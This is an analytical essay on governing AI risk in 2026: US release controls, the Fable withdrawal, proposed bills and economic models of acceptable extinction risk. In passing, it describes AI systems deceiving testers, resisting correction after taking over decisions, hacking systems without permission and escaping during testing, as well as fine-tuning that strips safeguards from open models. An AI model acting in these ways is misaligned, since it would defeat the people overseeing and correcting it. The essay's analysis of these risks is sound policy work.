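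Survivorship also biases the historical record, because nobody would be left to write about a technology that had killed everyone. Even without this bias, 81 years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would have been 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. Nielsen says that on at least two occasions a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

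### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI is much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. Amateurs have produced plausible bomb designs, but they can't get the highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a few governments control fairly well. The most advanced AI also has a bottleneck, because training it takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. But once a company has trained a model, copying the weights costs almost nothing.

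Safeguards are also easy to remove from a copied model. Nielsen discusses Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants so that the model would be bad at designing them. But they released the model openly, so other people could probably train it on those viruses. In a separate experiment, researchers spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be far more helpful to someone trying to create a pandemic. Regulators can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded the way they can recall a drug or ground an aircraft.

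Fire safety may be a better model for a hazard that is so widely available. Governments require safer buildings rather than harmless matches, and Nielsen reports that by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. This approach resembles the resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan want, and it shows that resilience can involve plenty of regulation. Unlike fire, though, a misaligned AI system might look for ways around the safeguards.

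Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Drugs and airliners are closer comparisons, because their regulators also depend on what companies tell them. But the FDA and the FAA know fairly well what to look for, and they can count the patients who get ill during trials and the planes that crash. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a highly capable AI system would turn against its makers. In that respect, AI is more like the Castle Bravo nuclear test, where experts had calculated the yield but did not know what they had missed.

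AI also develops much faster than the governments in these cases acted. Nine years passed between Bravo and the test ban, and a quarter of a century between Hiroshima and the NPT. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for almost 18 years. The leading AI companies are only months apart, so a secret project that stayed hidden for even one year could overtake every system under inspection.

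## What governments have done about AI

In June 2026, the US government began deciding when AI companies could release their most powerful models, although Congress had passed no law for this. In *The Many Open Questions*, Adam Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. This system is the best available test of Tabarrok's view that governments handle AI risk badly, because in most other cases governments have so far only planned rules, postponed them or asked companies to act voluntarily.

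### Early access for the government

In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to show such models to the government before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), was meant to improve security without "overly burdensome regulation".

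According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to design a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government up to 30 days of access before any other trusted partner gets it. A draft that Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

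The order deals with one kind of misuse. A model could be badly misaligned and still fall below the threshold if it was poor at hacking.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner points out that the public doesn't know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release it.

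Secrecy has some justification, since a company that knew the exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat companies equally, and unequal treatment is one of the main signs of regulatory capture. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) and *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, both criticise the secrecy. RUSI also worries that decisions about who may use AI are moving out of open politics.

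Other critics think the order is too weak. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers it a good basis for regulation but wants it to be mandatory. Another article on the same legal site, Just Security, argues that the president could not lawfully have required permits without a statute. The framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download, so even if it works perfectly, a hacker can wait until an open model is good enough. A lobbyist told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

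### Two models withdrawn and one delayed

The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its toned-down version, Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on 9 June. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

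The government was concerned that users could get around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with certain hacking tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The two sides then spent several weeks discussing how to limit misuse. MeriTalk reports that the government allowed a partial return of Mythos on 27 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable was back on 1 July, after 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

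If the flaw was dangerous, the shutdown gave Anthropic time to deal with it before many people had used it. But *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* describes an open letter whose signatories said that other widely available models, including the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could already do similar things. If they were right, the shutdown did little to stop attackers, who could use those models, and it deprived security experts of one of their best tools. The same article says the episode alarmed other countries, which already feared that Washington could switch off the AI they depend on. That gives them a reason to build their own or buy from China, which could make the race harder to control.

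Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime. The government acted after the release, apparently because of a report from Amazon, and had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. It was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of AI, so it is hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to punish the company. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, is just as critical of the process but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

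The next company, OpenAI, did not wait for an order. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government, and said the government had requested this. Altman called this "bad news". By 8 July, the administration had approved a general release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. That seems exaggerated for a 12-day delay, since the best open Chinese models are months behind. However, the benefit may have been equally small, since neither OpenAI nor the government has said what the government learned during the delay.

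The effect on later releases probably matters more than either delay. The Center for American Progress sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer of a powerful model. It also worries that a president could block one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family had invested in. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examines unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knows. If so, the two public cases are only a small part of what the government is doing.

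Officials acted within days of Fable's release, which contradicts Tabarrok's prediction that they would ignore a dangerous technology until it was too late. But the danger was an ordinary national security problem that could hurt Americans immediately, so their response supports his other prediction, that officials will care about problems of this kind.

### Audits before standards

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

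The accord might eventually cover more than the June order does, because auditors could look for signs of misalignment as well as misuse. The first deadline has not passed, so it is too early to judge. Oddly, though, companies have to choose their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards, and a company that picks its own auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

Governments could also do the testing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI proposal that also relied on private assessors. Because there are only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, but it would need enough staff to keep up with every release. The same report warns that a rule requiring tests before release is only as strong as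 the agency that runs them, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department.

### A reported request to stop code-breaking research

Earlier this year, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects online banking and private messages, and promptly told the government. On 2 December, the NSA urged an immediate move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses did not affect these standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

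VandeHei reports that the Trump administration also asked the companies to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to him, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies did not mention a pause in their statement.

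The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants companies to be careful about what they disclose but objects to slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Codes become trustworthy by surviving attempts to break them, and she doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If American researchers stopped, others could find the same weaknesses and keep them secret. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no such financial interest would make the same argument about testing.

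Her objection is strong against a permanent halt but weaker against a short pause. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If a pause delayed a working attack by six months, they could finish most of that move before anyone could steal the attack. But many other organisations will take much longer, and a pause would not stop a foreign laboratory that is already close to the same discovery. The best policy therefore depends on whether an adversary is more likely to steal the attack or find it independently, which outsiders can't judge while the details are secret.

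If the government did make the request, officials were willing to restrain AI research before anyone had been harmed. They also apparently chose a narrow area, and restricting that gives up much less than pausing all advanced AI would.

### Governments as users of AI

The military was getting more AI while the Commerce Department restricted what the public could use. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents this as a way to make the American military the leader in using AI.

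The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous killing shows how little a single company can do to limit such uses. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work one day after the government acted against Anthropic. The administration has since been fighting in federal court to keep calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. A company's refusal to sell for a particular purpose restrains the state only if competitors refuse too. The dispute also gives other companies a reason not to ask for limits.

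The next step is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite the Pentagon's drone programmes. DefenseScoop reported in December that an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the command's start date.

Work on international rules is moving more slowly. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start writing rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to produce a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If everyone meets their deadlines, the American command will have been operating for about a year by the time the text is ready.

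The American and Chinese presidents also discussed AI in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. An unwritten promise is hard to enforce, and "involved" could mean that a human chooses each target or only that a human switches the system on.

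Tabarrok predicted that states would restrict private AI while building military AI. The United States has done something close to this, although its restrictions have so far delayed releases without stopping companies from developing more powerful models. Narrow military systems, such as a drone that recognises vehicles, may not raise the risk of extinction much. But military use does raise the risk of a coup, and the limits on public releases do not reduce that risk.

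### Postponement in Europe, warnings and promotion in China

The European Union has the most detailed AI law but has postponed a large part of it. Under the AI Act, companies have extra duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the dates for these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready.

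The delay probably has little effect on catastrophic risk. The postponed duties deal mainly with unfairness and everyday safety, while the rules on the most advanced general-purpose models, including the duty to report serious incidents, are in a separate part of the law. The delay is more worrying as a precedent, because if the EU could not write standards in time for job-screening systems, which people have used for years, it may find it harder still to write them for misaligned AI. The EU can also act quickly on a harm that everyone can see. The same amendment bans apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

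Chinese officials increasingly talk about AI the way people who fear human extinction do. In November, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life. In October, the commerce ministry had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. AsiaOne reported that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that open-source exports would get simpler licences.

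China is also trying to get people to use AI as fast as possible. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. This can be compatible with concern about AI risk, since a government can spread today's models and still limit more dangerous ones. But a warning in a party journal doesn't commit the government to act, and China has not yet shown that it would slow down its own leading companies.

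The United States similarly warns about AI while promoting it. The administration's July 2025 plan declared a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence", according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. In February 2026, an American delegation went to a summit in India to promote American AI and reject global governance of it, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Four months later, the administration was holding back American models.

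Any judgement about whether governments raise or lower the risk from AI should include what they do to promote it. If a government delays a release by 12 days but speeds up development by months through subsidies, chip deals and military contracts, it probably makes a catastrophe more likely overall. Nobody has measured how much this support speeds up development, so the effect is easy to overlook.

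### How much control worried people want

Politicians and companies that say they fear advanced AI disagree about how much power the state should have over it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. In October, Politico published a fourth proposal, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found it too weak.

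| Proposal | Who tests models | When the government can block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | When it finds the model dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By default, until it approves the release | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | When the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Remain |
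| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who need no licence | Only after showing a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Some overridden |

The proposals differ most in how they handle uncertain evidence. Suppose a new model shows ambiguous signs of deceiving its testers. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could withhold approval until the developer explained the signs. Under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which would be very hard to do with ambiguous signs. But Anthropic's bill would also make it harder for officials to block a harmless model for political reasons. Under that bill, the evidence made public in June would probably not have been enough to take Fable away from its users.

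The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in dealing with misalignment. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because a misaligned system could do harm inside the company long before its release. CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Members of both parties support the Act, although Tabarrok had not expected any government even to consider such rules.

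Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development.

Senator Adam Schiff wrote the MONITOR Act, which would make the administration's current practice official by requiring developers to get approval before each release. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) says he has heard for years about AI's existential threat to humankind. He compares AI to social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

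In June, Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). Its leaked bill made it much harder to block a model than that statement suggests. In *AI #173*, the commentator Zvi had already described the duties for developers in an earlier set of the company's proposals as unambitious. Anthropic had just lost two models for 19 days, so it had good reason to want protection from arbitrary officials, but it would also earn more under a weak law. After the criticism, it said the wording about state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

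People who worry about AI have disagreed about state laws as much as about federal power. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress removed most of the limits on states.

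Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a narrower version on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would still have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's latest revision would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally signed on to it. The change pleased people who wanted states to stay free to regulate, but the bill may have lost its main Republican supporter as a result.

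The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to reverse the decision. It worries mainly about what this president would do with secret power over AI, while Schiff worries mainly about what companies will do without supervision.

None of these proposals is law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The executive branch has acted repeatedly, which helps explain why American control of AI has so far been fast, secret and easy to reverse. Trump repealed President Biden's order on AI, and the next president could repeal Trump's.

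### Why the record cannot yield an estimate of risk

No catastrophe has followed any of these acts, but this says almost nothing about whether they lowered the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% a year without government control, and you want to know whether control has cut it to 5%. You start out thinking that control is equally likely to have worked or to have had no effect. The chance of getting through the six months since the June order without a catastrophe is:

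if control worked: (1 − 0.05)^0.5 ≈ 0.975

if it had no effect: (1 − 0.10)^0.5 ≈ 0.949

Half a year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether or not control worked, so it should barely change your mind. The new probability that control worked is 0.975 / (0.975 + 0.949), or about 51%. At this rate, you would need roughly 54 years without a catastrophe to be 95% sure, and longer if the yearly risk is lower than in this example.

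Even a much longer record would make it hard to measure the effects of the government's actions, because there is no second United States that left AI companies alone. The export controls, the delay of GPT-5.6, the accord and the military contracts all came within a few months, while AI became much more powerful. If the risk rose in 2026, the government may have failed, or it may have prevented a larger rise. Some effects will also take years to appear. For example, a secret licensing system could prevent a cyberattack this year and help a future president seize power in 2032.

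Smaller incidents are more common than catastrophes, so they could provide a quicker test of whether government rules reduce AI risk. The Center for American Progress mentions numerous recent cases in which AI models hacked other systems without permission. But a government that requires companies to report such cases will hear about more of them, even if fewer happen, so researchers would also need to know how many cases companies found and didn't disclose before the requirement.

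## Economic models of risk against benefit

Even if someone could measure how much government control lowers the risk from AI, people would still have to decide how much of AI's benefit to give up for that reduction. Economists address this by calculating a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which developing AI is still worthwhile in a given model. Published cutoffs range from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 90%. Most of this spread comes from the models' assumptions about the value of wealth, longer lives and future people.

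### When to switch the AI off

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption per person by a rate *g* each year but also has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then live at their new standard of living forever. If consumption starts at *c*₀, it ends at *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and the chance of surviving is e^(−*δT*). Expected welfare is proportional to the product of survival and utility:

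e^(−*δT*) × u(*c*₀e^(*gT*))

Here u(*c*) is utility, the well-being a person gets from a year of consuming *c*, and being dead counts as zero. Running the AI slightly longer puts u(*c*) at risk with probability *δ*. It also raises consumption by *g* × *c*, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(*c*) to utility. Society should therefore continue as long as:

*δ* × u(*c*) < *g* × *c* × u′(*c*)

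Dividing both sides by *δ* × *c* × u′(*c*) gives the stopping rule:

u(*c*) / (*c* × u′(*c*)) < *g* / *δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10, so society should keep the AI running until a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year.

To estimate the value of a year of life today, Jones starts with the roughly $10 million that American policymakers assign to a life. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, this is $250,000 a year. He puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so a year of life is worth about six times that. This is below the threshold of ten, so by his model society should switch the AI on.

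How long it should run depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption counts as 1, utility is 6 + ln *c*, and so is the value of a year of life. It reaches 10 when ln *c* = 4, which means that people have become about 55 times richer. At 10% growth, this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is:

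1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%

A planner with these preferences would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a two-in-three chance of making everyone 55 times richer. But if the yearly risk were 2%, the limit on the value of a year of life would be 5 instead of 10. A year of life is already worth more than 5, so the same planner would never switch the AI on.

Jones calls the 1% and 2% risks "completely made up", and the value of life is also uncertain enough to change the results. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a newer consumption figure of $56,000, which would make a year of life worth only about 4.5 times yearly consumption. With that value and a 1% yearly risk, the planner would run the AI for 55 years and accept a 42% chance of extinction. At 2%, the planner would run it for five years instead of not at all.

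### Richer lives and longer lives

Log utility probably overstates what great wealth is worth. Economists use a number called risk aversion to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. It is 1 for log utility. When it is 2, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the doubling before. In Jones's calibration, utility is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich and 6.75 for someone four times as rich. It never reaches 7, so even unlimited wealth would make life only about a sixth better.

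The value of a year of life is now 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. The planner stops after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. With risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, having accepted a chance of about 2%.

Rich and poor people should also disagree about how long to run the AI. With risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption and would run the AI for much longer. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their own yearly consumption and would switch the AI off at once.

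Jones's second model adds longer lives, and society faces the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. Consumption grows at 2% a year without AI. With AI, it grows at 10% a year or becomes unlimited immediately. AI may also halve the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the risk cutoffs.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
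|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the cutoff so much because extra years don't lose their value the way extra money does. In this model, each future year counts for about 2% less than the one before, because people discount the future by 1% a year and 1% of them die each year. A steady level of well-being is therefore worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of it. If the death rate halves, it is worth 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years. A chance at 67 years is better than a certain 50 if the risk of getting nothing is below 25%, even if nobody gets richer. Greater wealth raises that cutoff by only a few percentage points.

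The result also relies on the assumption that lifespans would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same gain within a few decades, the cutoff would be much lower. Jones points out that the model also omits society's option to delay the AI until researchers have made it safer.

### How a cutoff can fall below 1%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model and reach far stricter conclusions. If AI raised growth to 30% a year and people discounted the future by 3%, the highest acceptable chance of extinction would be 45% with log utility, 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5, and about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic, so in their baseline even a 1-in-300 chance of extinction is too high.

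Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, rather than basing the value of life on what people pay to avoid dying. Their numbers imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times yearly consumption, or more than $17 million at Jones's consumption figure. American policymakers use a value about one-seventieth as large. If a year of life were worth six times yearly consumption, as in Jones, and everything else stayed the same, the cutoff would be about 16%, not 0.28%.

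A more useful part of Growiec and Prettner's work covers catastrophes that happen later. An AI could share human aims when it takes over important decisions, but resist correction when circumstances change or people discover a mistake in those aims. Growiec and Prettner calculate the total risk from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over (*p*₂), that it is misaligned from the start (*p*₃), and that an initially aligned AI can't be corrected (*p*₄).

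chance of doom = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄)

If each probability is 50%, the total risk is about 19%, and a third of it comes from systems that were aligned at first. Comparing a cutoff only with the risk at launch would leave out that third.

### Bostrom's case for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) defends a much higher cutoff by considering only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will die without a great advance in medicine, so forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either.

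He puts the average remaining life at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and half of all people are older than about 30. He then assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People would live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

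(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that ageing ends. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% figure also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, people can improve their odds by waiting, although some of them will die in the meantime. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), *P* the current risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which that risk falls. A short wait raises the chance of success in proportion to *r* × *P* and also gives people a little more of their present lives, which adds *m*₁. But a share *m*₀ of people die each year who would have had a chance of 1 − *P* of a very long life. The best moment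 to launch is when the gain from waiting equals the loss:

*r* × *P* + *m*₁ = *m*₀ × (1 − *P*)

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

The table applies this formula to different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
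| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| **Risk at which to launch** | 69% | 19% | 3% |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

These waits are too short because the model overestimates how many people will die in the near future. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die every year, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Today's population will die faster as it ages, but the first few years of delay would still involve less than a third of the deaths he assumes. At the actual rate, people who face a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait roughly ten years instead of eight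 months.

### Discounting, better lives and a late pause

Bostrom adds several refinements to the model, and their effects partly cancel out. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years. It grows to 11.3 years if people discount the future by 3% a year, because the distant centuries they might gain are then worth less to them. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life today, the best wait falls to 6.7 years.

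People may also value their thousandth extra year less than their tenth. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or ends it immediately. Bostrom models this with a mild curve from health economics, on which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. In the simple choice between now and never, this lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93%.

A more important refinement is to let the rate of safety progress vary over time. Bostrom expects moderate progress until researchers have a system capable of AGI, then rapid progress for weeks or months because they can study the actual system and use it to help with the work. After a year or so, progress slows again. Under these assumptions, the best pause usually comes after the system exists but before anyone deploys it widely, and lasts a few months to a few years. He sums up this strategy as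 "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve it, because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

This strategy requires people to stop when the system is most valuable. It also assumes they can study a dangerous system without losing control of it. A system that could escape during testing would pose a risk even before the pause.

Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. If chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs are banned, AI may advance abruptly when the ban ends. A temporary halt could also become permanent, or leave behind a powerful enforcement agency that makes society more totalitarian.

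Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he acknowledges that leads are now only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also last too long or move the work to the military. An international ban might avoid a military exemption, but it would be the most likely to become permanent, since no country would be free to resume. Bostrom concludes that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

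### Future people, consent and distribution

Bostrom's model gives no weight to the future people whom extinction would prevent from ever living. He has told critics that he doesn't endorse this view overall. He considers it one part of a fuller moral view, and says that governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people in distant millennia. In 2003 he instead gave weight to future people, and showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's future safer.

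The critics have the better argument, because caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Even a little concern changes the result. In Bostrom's own model, people who face a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year do best by launching after eight months, when the risk is still 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, they could wait almost 11 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

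Giving more weight to future people doesn't always favour caution in these models. When Jones puts much more weight on the future, the cutoff for unlimited wealth with risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too. The increase holds only if the choice is between AI now and AI never. If humanity could launch a safer system in 50 years, nearly all those later generations would still live longer.

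The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company or government would launch superintelligence on behalf of everyone, including people who don't want to live for 1,400 years or who care more about their children's future than their own. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences, but replies that concern for children is a reason to wait and concern for ageing parents a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. This reply addresses what would benefit people but not consent, which patients may withhold even when an operation would benefit them.

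Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose and the least time to wait, so a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner. His argument assumes that the benefits reach these people, and he leaves the question of who would profit most to other work.

His use of averages creates another problem. He notes that *x* can also stand for the expected share of people who die. Under his formula, a launch that is certain to kill 90% of humanity would then be worthwhile if the other 10% lived for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 to 140 years. Almost nobody would accept that trade. Jones acknowledges a related weakness in his own model, in which the certain death of 10% of people is no better than a 10% chance of extinction.

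### The price of a one-year pause

Barnett's test, from the comments under Tabarrok's essay, is much simpler. To pass, a one-year pause must cut the risk of catastrophe for people now alive by at least 0.7 percentage points, to match the 0.7% of people who die each year.

The test is slightly too strict, because delay costs people their long lives only if the AI would have gone well. Let *p* be the risk without a pause, *d* the share of people who die during it, and Δ the reduction in risk. Without a pause, a person has a chance of 1 − *p* of reaching the good outcome. With one, the chance is (1 − *d*) × (1 − *p* + Δ). The two are equal when:

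Δ = *d* × (1 − *p*) / (1 − *d*)

To be worthwhile, the pause must cut the risk by 0.63 percentage points if the risk is 10%, but by only 0.14 points if it is 80%. People who are very worried about AI therefore have two reasons to favour a pause, since they expect it to remove more risk and expect to lose less by waiting.

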